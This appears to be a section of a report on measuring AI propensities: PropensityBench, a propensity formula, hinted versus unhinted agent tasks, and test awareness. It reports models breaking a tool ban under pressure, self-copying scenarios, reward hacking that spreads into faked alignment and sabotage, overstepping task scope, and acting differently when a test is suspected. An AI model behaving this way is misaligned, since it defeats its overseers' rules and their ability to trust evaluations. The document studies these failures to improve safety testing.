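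Many propensity tests are questionnaires that describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an *agent* would behave, meaning a system in which software around the model feeds it information and carries out its actions. In one of their examples, the questionnaire tells a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would do so. An agent in a real company would get the same facts in a stream of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about the new version, with nothing to point out that there was a decision to make.

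So the questionnaire presents the model with the opportunity to act, whereas an agent would have to notice it unprompted. A model might answer that it would copy itself but never notice a chance to, or answer that it would not but do so as one step in a longer task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that how well answers predict behaviour is still an open question.

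### PropensityBench: a forbidden tool and a broken safe one

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents' actions rather than their statements. It has 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gathering resources without permission). In each scenario, the agent gets a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, either of which would complete it. The instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do.

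Each time the agent uses the safe tool correctly, the tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. The agent can keep trying, stop, or use the forbidden tool. Up to twelve messages then raise the pressure in one of six ways, such as a shorter deadline, growing financial losses or talk of replacing the agent. Applying all six kinds of pressure to each of 979 scenarios gives 5,874 tasks. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at least once.

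| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Scores without pressure were a poor predictor of scores under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same at first, but under pressure one used the forbidden tool in 12% of tasks and the other in 78%. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because a single use counts and the pressure messages give the agent up to thirteen rounds in which to use the tool instead of one. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using it in each round would score 5% after one round and 49% after thirteen.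 However, many models used the forbidden tool straight after a new message, which suggests that the messages themselves had an effect.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time on average. But they failed to apply the rule when they acted, much as the younger children Flavell studied had a memory strategy available and did not use it. The effect of tool names fits this reading. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool for forcing higher access privileges so that it seemed only to switch on direct access to logs, without changing its function or the warnings. Such changes raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, so its restraint evidently depended a good deal on an alarming word in the tool's name.

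Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was only about 0.10, and they conclude that general ability is largely decoupled from safety propensity. But with only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The data don't show a link between ability and safety, but they don't rule out a moderate one in either direction.

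Because the safe tool is broken, an agent can finish the job only by breaking the rule. This test is a good way to find out how an agent behaves when following a rule means failing the task, but a poor way to estimate how often agents will break rules in real work, where safe methods usually function and a person may be available to help.

### A formula for propensity

A score like this one mixes the strength of a model's tendency with the strength of the temptation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to separate them, as psychologists separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. A model does well on a question when its propensity θ lies within the ideal band described in the previous section. With *r* as half the band's width, the full formula for the chance of success is

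σ(*a*′(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*′(*b*ᵤ − θ)) / σ(*a*′*r*)², where *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1

The denominator makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, whatever the band's width. The adjustment to *a* makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near one half at the edges. For a band from −1 to 1 with *a* = 1, a model in the middle (θ = 0) always succeeds, one at the edge (θ = 1) succeeds 57% of the time, and one outside the band (θ = 2) succeeds 7% of the time.

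As the upper limit *b*ᵤ goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary curve for a capability, where having more of the trait is always better.

To use the formula, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate the band for each question from a written guide, then calculated the θ that best fitted a model's right and wrong answers. They also instructed each model to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths. The measured propensity usually followed the instruction closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. One exception was a model that barely responded to instructions to be introverted or extraverted (a correlation of 0.12). A measured propensity therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and it is worth measuring separately how much a prompt can change it.

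They then checked whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained one predictor on the abilities that each question demands and another on those abilities plus the propensities, and scored both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six existing tests, the propensities added 0.0015 when the predictor had been trained on results from the same tests, a difference that could easily be chance. They added 0.019 when the predictor was applied to a test left out of its training, a small but statistically reliable gain. The larger gain on new tests seems plausible, since results from a familiar test already reflect a model's habits there. Safety evaluators usually have to predict behaviour in situations they have not tested.

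### Hints in a long autonomous task

Evaluators who want a model's best performance often give it hints, and a hint that names the right strategy removes the need to choose one. The score then measures how well the model carries out the strategy, but overstates what the model would achieve alone. Without the hint, a failure may mean only that the model chose badly, so the score can understate its skill. The gap between the two scores can be small in a single step and very large in a long task.

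Suppose an agent has to test the defences of a simulated computer network. At several points it must choose a method, such as continuing to guess passwords or reading a settings file it has already found. It picks the right method 80% of the time and, when it does, carries it out successfully 95% of the time. One failure ends the attempt. Suppose RL then raises the share of right picks to 95% and changes nothing else. The table shows the percentage chance of finishing the whole task.

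| Points where it must choose | Evaluator names the right method each time | Agent chooses, before RL | Agent chooses, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 76 | 90 |
| 4 | 81 | 33 | 66 |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 36 |

With ten choices, evaluators who gave hints would report 60% success both before and after RL and conclude that nothing had changed, even though the agent working alone had become more than five times as likely to succeed. Evaluators who gave no hints would see the change, but before RL they might report that the model was nearly incapable of the task, although a user who knew which methods to suggest could have helped it succeed more than half the time.

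The relevant figure depends on who chooses which methods to use. The hinted figure is relevant to misuse by experts, who can make those choices for the model. Shevlane and colleagues note that users can provide some of the capabilities that a dangerous plan needs. The unaided figures are relevant to the risk from an agent that acts without supervision. Misuse by beginners lies somewhere in between, because they have some knowledge of which methods to try.

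Real agents can also recover from mistakes. If the agent before RL could notice a wrong choice and try again once at each point, its chance of finishing the ten-choice task would rise from 6% to about 40%. Noticing a mistake in time depends on *discrimination*, and a test that stops the agent at its first mistake would not measure this ability to notice.

Evaluators would learn the most by running the same task without hints, with a general instruction to consider other methods, and with the right method named at each point. The differences show how much the agent loses by choosing methods poorly and how much of that loss a simple prompt recovers. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to record the system's version, tools and environment, the elicitation procedure, and the criteria for success. Without that record, a reader could not tell that scores of 60% and 6% came from the same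 model.

### When training changes use more than skill

Reward hacking is a clear example of a skill that a model can have well before it uses it. It means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about such tricks through extra training documents or the prompt. They then ran RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked, and the model learned to use them.

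Because the model was given the information about the tricks before RL, RL mainly changed whether it used them, though practice may also have made it better at them. The misbehaviour also spread beyond programming rewards, and in other tests the model pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that the tricks were acceptable, it still learned them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A capability test for reward hacking would have found the same skill in both versions. The researchers chose tasks they knew were exploitable and supplied the tricks, so the study shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

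A test that counts only completed misdeeds is harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators give an older and a newer model the same simulated task and tell both to stay within it. The newer model successfully attacks a system outside the task in 30% of runs, and the older one does so in 6%.

A completed attack takes both inclination and skill, so the rate is the share of runs in which the model tries, multiplied by its success rate when it does. The two models' rates are consistent with a difference in inclination alone or in skill alone. If both models succeeded in 90% of their attempts, the newer one tried in about 33% of runs and the older one in 7%, so they differ only in inclination. If both tried in 35% of runs, the newer one succeeded in 86% of its attempts and the older one in 17%, so they differ only in skill.

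The newer model completed the attack in 30% of runs, so it must have tried in at least that many, but the older one may have tried and failed many times. Counting attempts would help separate inclination from ability, as would instructing each model to carry out the same attack in the same simulation and measuring how often it succeeds. Even then, the comparison would not show that RL caused the difference, because the models may also differ in earlier training, size and much else.

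A finding that a model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope can have two different explanations. The model may not recognise where its authority ends, or it may recognise the limit and cross it anyway, as the models in PropensityBench did. Clearer instructions might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.

### When a model recognises a test

Shevlane and colleagues count the ability to tell training, testing and ordinary use apart as a dangerous capability, because it allows a model to behave differently in each. A model that behaves better in tests has learned *when* to behave well, but evaluators want it to behave well in use too. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be tests and in 20% of the others. If it recognises 80% of test cases, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests,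 its rate in use will be about 19%.

This problem has already undermined some evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that it often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied what models write when they suspect they are being tested. They took the 55 harmful requests that had prompted the most such remarks from Qwen3-32B and sampled 500 answers to each. Another model sorted the reasoning by what the answering model thought the user was testing.

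| What the reasoning mentions | Share of answers (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1 | 34.7 |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4 | 42.6 |
| A test of its safety | 10.9 | 79.8 |
| Both | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| A test, without saying of what | 4.0 | 77.2 |

Qwen3-32B refused 44.7% of the time overall, ten points more often than when it mentioned no test. If suspicion of being tested caused the extra refusals, the overall figure overstates how often the model would refuse real users. But requests that look more dangerous may prompt both refusals and talk of testing. When Zhuang and Aranguri gave every request equal weight, the gap narrowed but remained large: the model refused in 38.8% of answers that mentioned no test and 73.6% of those that mentioned a safety test. The requests tested are also the ones most likely to arouse suspicion, so the effect would probably be smaller on a typical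 set.

The table also shows why a single rate of "test awareness" is a weak measure. A model has a reason to comply if it thinks someone is testing its abilities, but a reason to refuse if it thinks someone is testing its limits. Some evaluators try to suppress test awareness with steering vectors. When Zhuang and Aranguri did this with Qwen3-32B, the share of suspicious answers that mentioned only a test of ability fell from 28.9% to 18.7%, while the share that mentioned only a test of safety fell from 43.9% to 37.7%. The kind of awareness most closely tied to refusal was therefore harder to remove. A model may also respond to signs of a test that its reasoning never mentions, so its written remarks are only part of the evidence.

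Training can produce a similar split in behavior without any mention of tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

### Testing again after each round of training

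Shevlane and colleagues recommended evaluating models at regular intervals during training, and again after release if developers update them. In the clock experiment, the choice of method settled early in RL, while execution took longer and improved only with harder problems. A short round of RL can therefore change what a model does on its own before tests with hints show any difference. This suggests repeating tests without hints, and tests that leave the choice of method open, after every round. Tests with hints can be less frequent unless the new training problems are harder.

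Smaller changes take more runs to detect. About 40 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a change as large as the gap between 6% and 30%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take about 770 runs of each, which could be expensive for an agent that works for hours. Evaluators could save effort by concentrating on situations where the earlier version sometimes misbehaved, but they might miss an entirely new tendency.

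Repeated testing can become unreliable if developers train against the results. Shevlane and colleagues warn that changes to training should address the underlying problem, not just improve scores on the available tests. If a developer applies RL until a model stops using PropensityBench's forbidden tools, the model may have learned to respect rules, or only to recognise situations in which the safe tool keeps failing. Testing it on scenarios never used in training would help show which, especially if some include tools with harmless-sounding names.

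Evaluators would also need to measure test awareness again after each round of RL. If misbehaviour falls from 10% to 4% while remarks about testing become twice as common, the model may have become safer, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Comparing only the runs without such remarks is a useful check but does not settle the question, because those runs may also be the ones that give the model the least incentive to misbehave.
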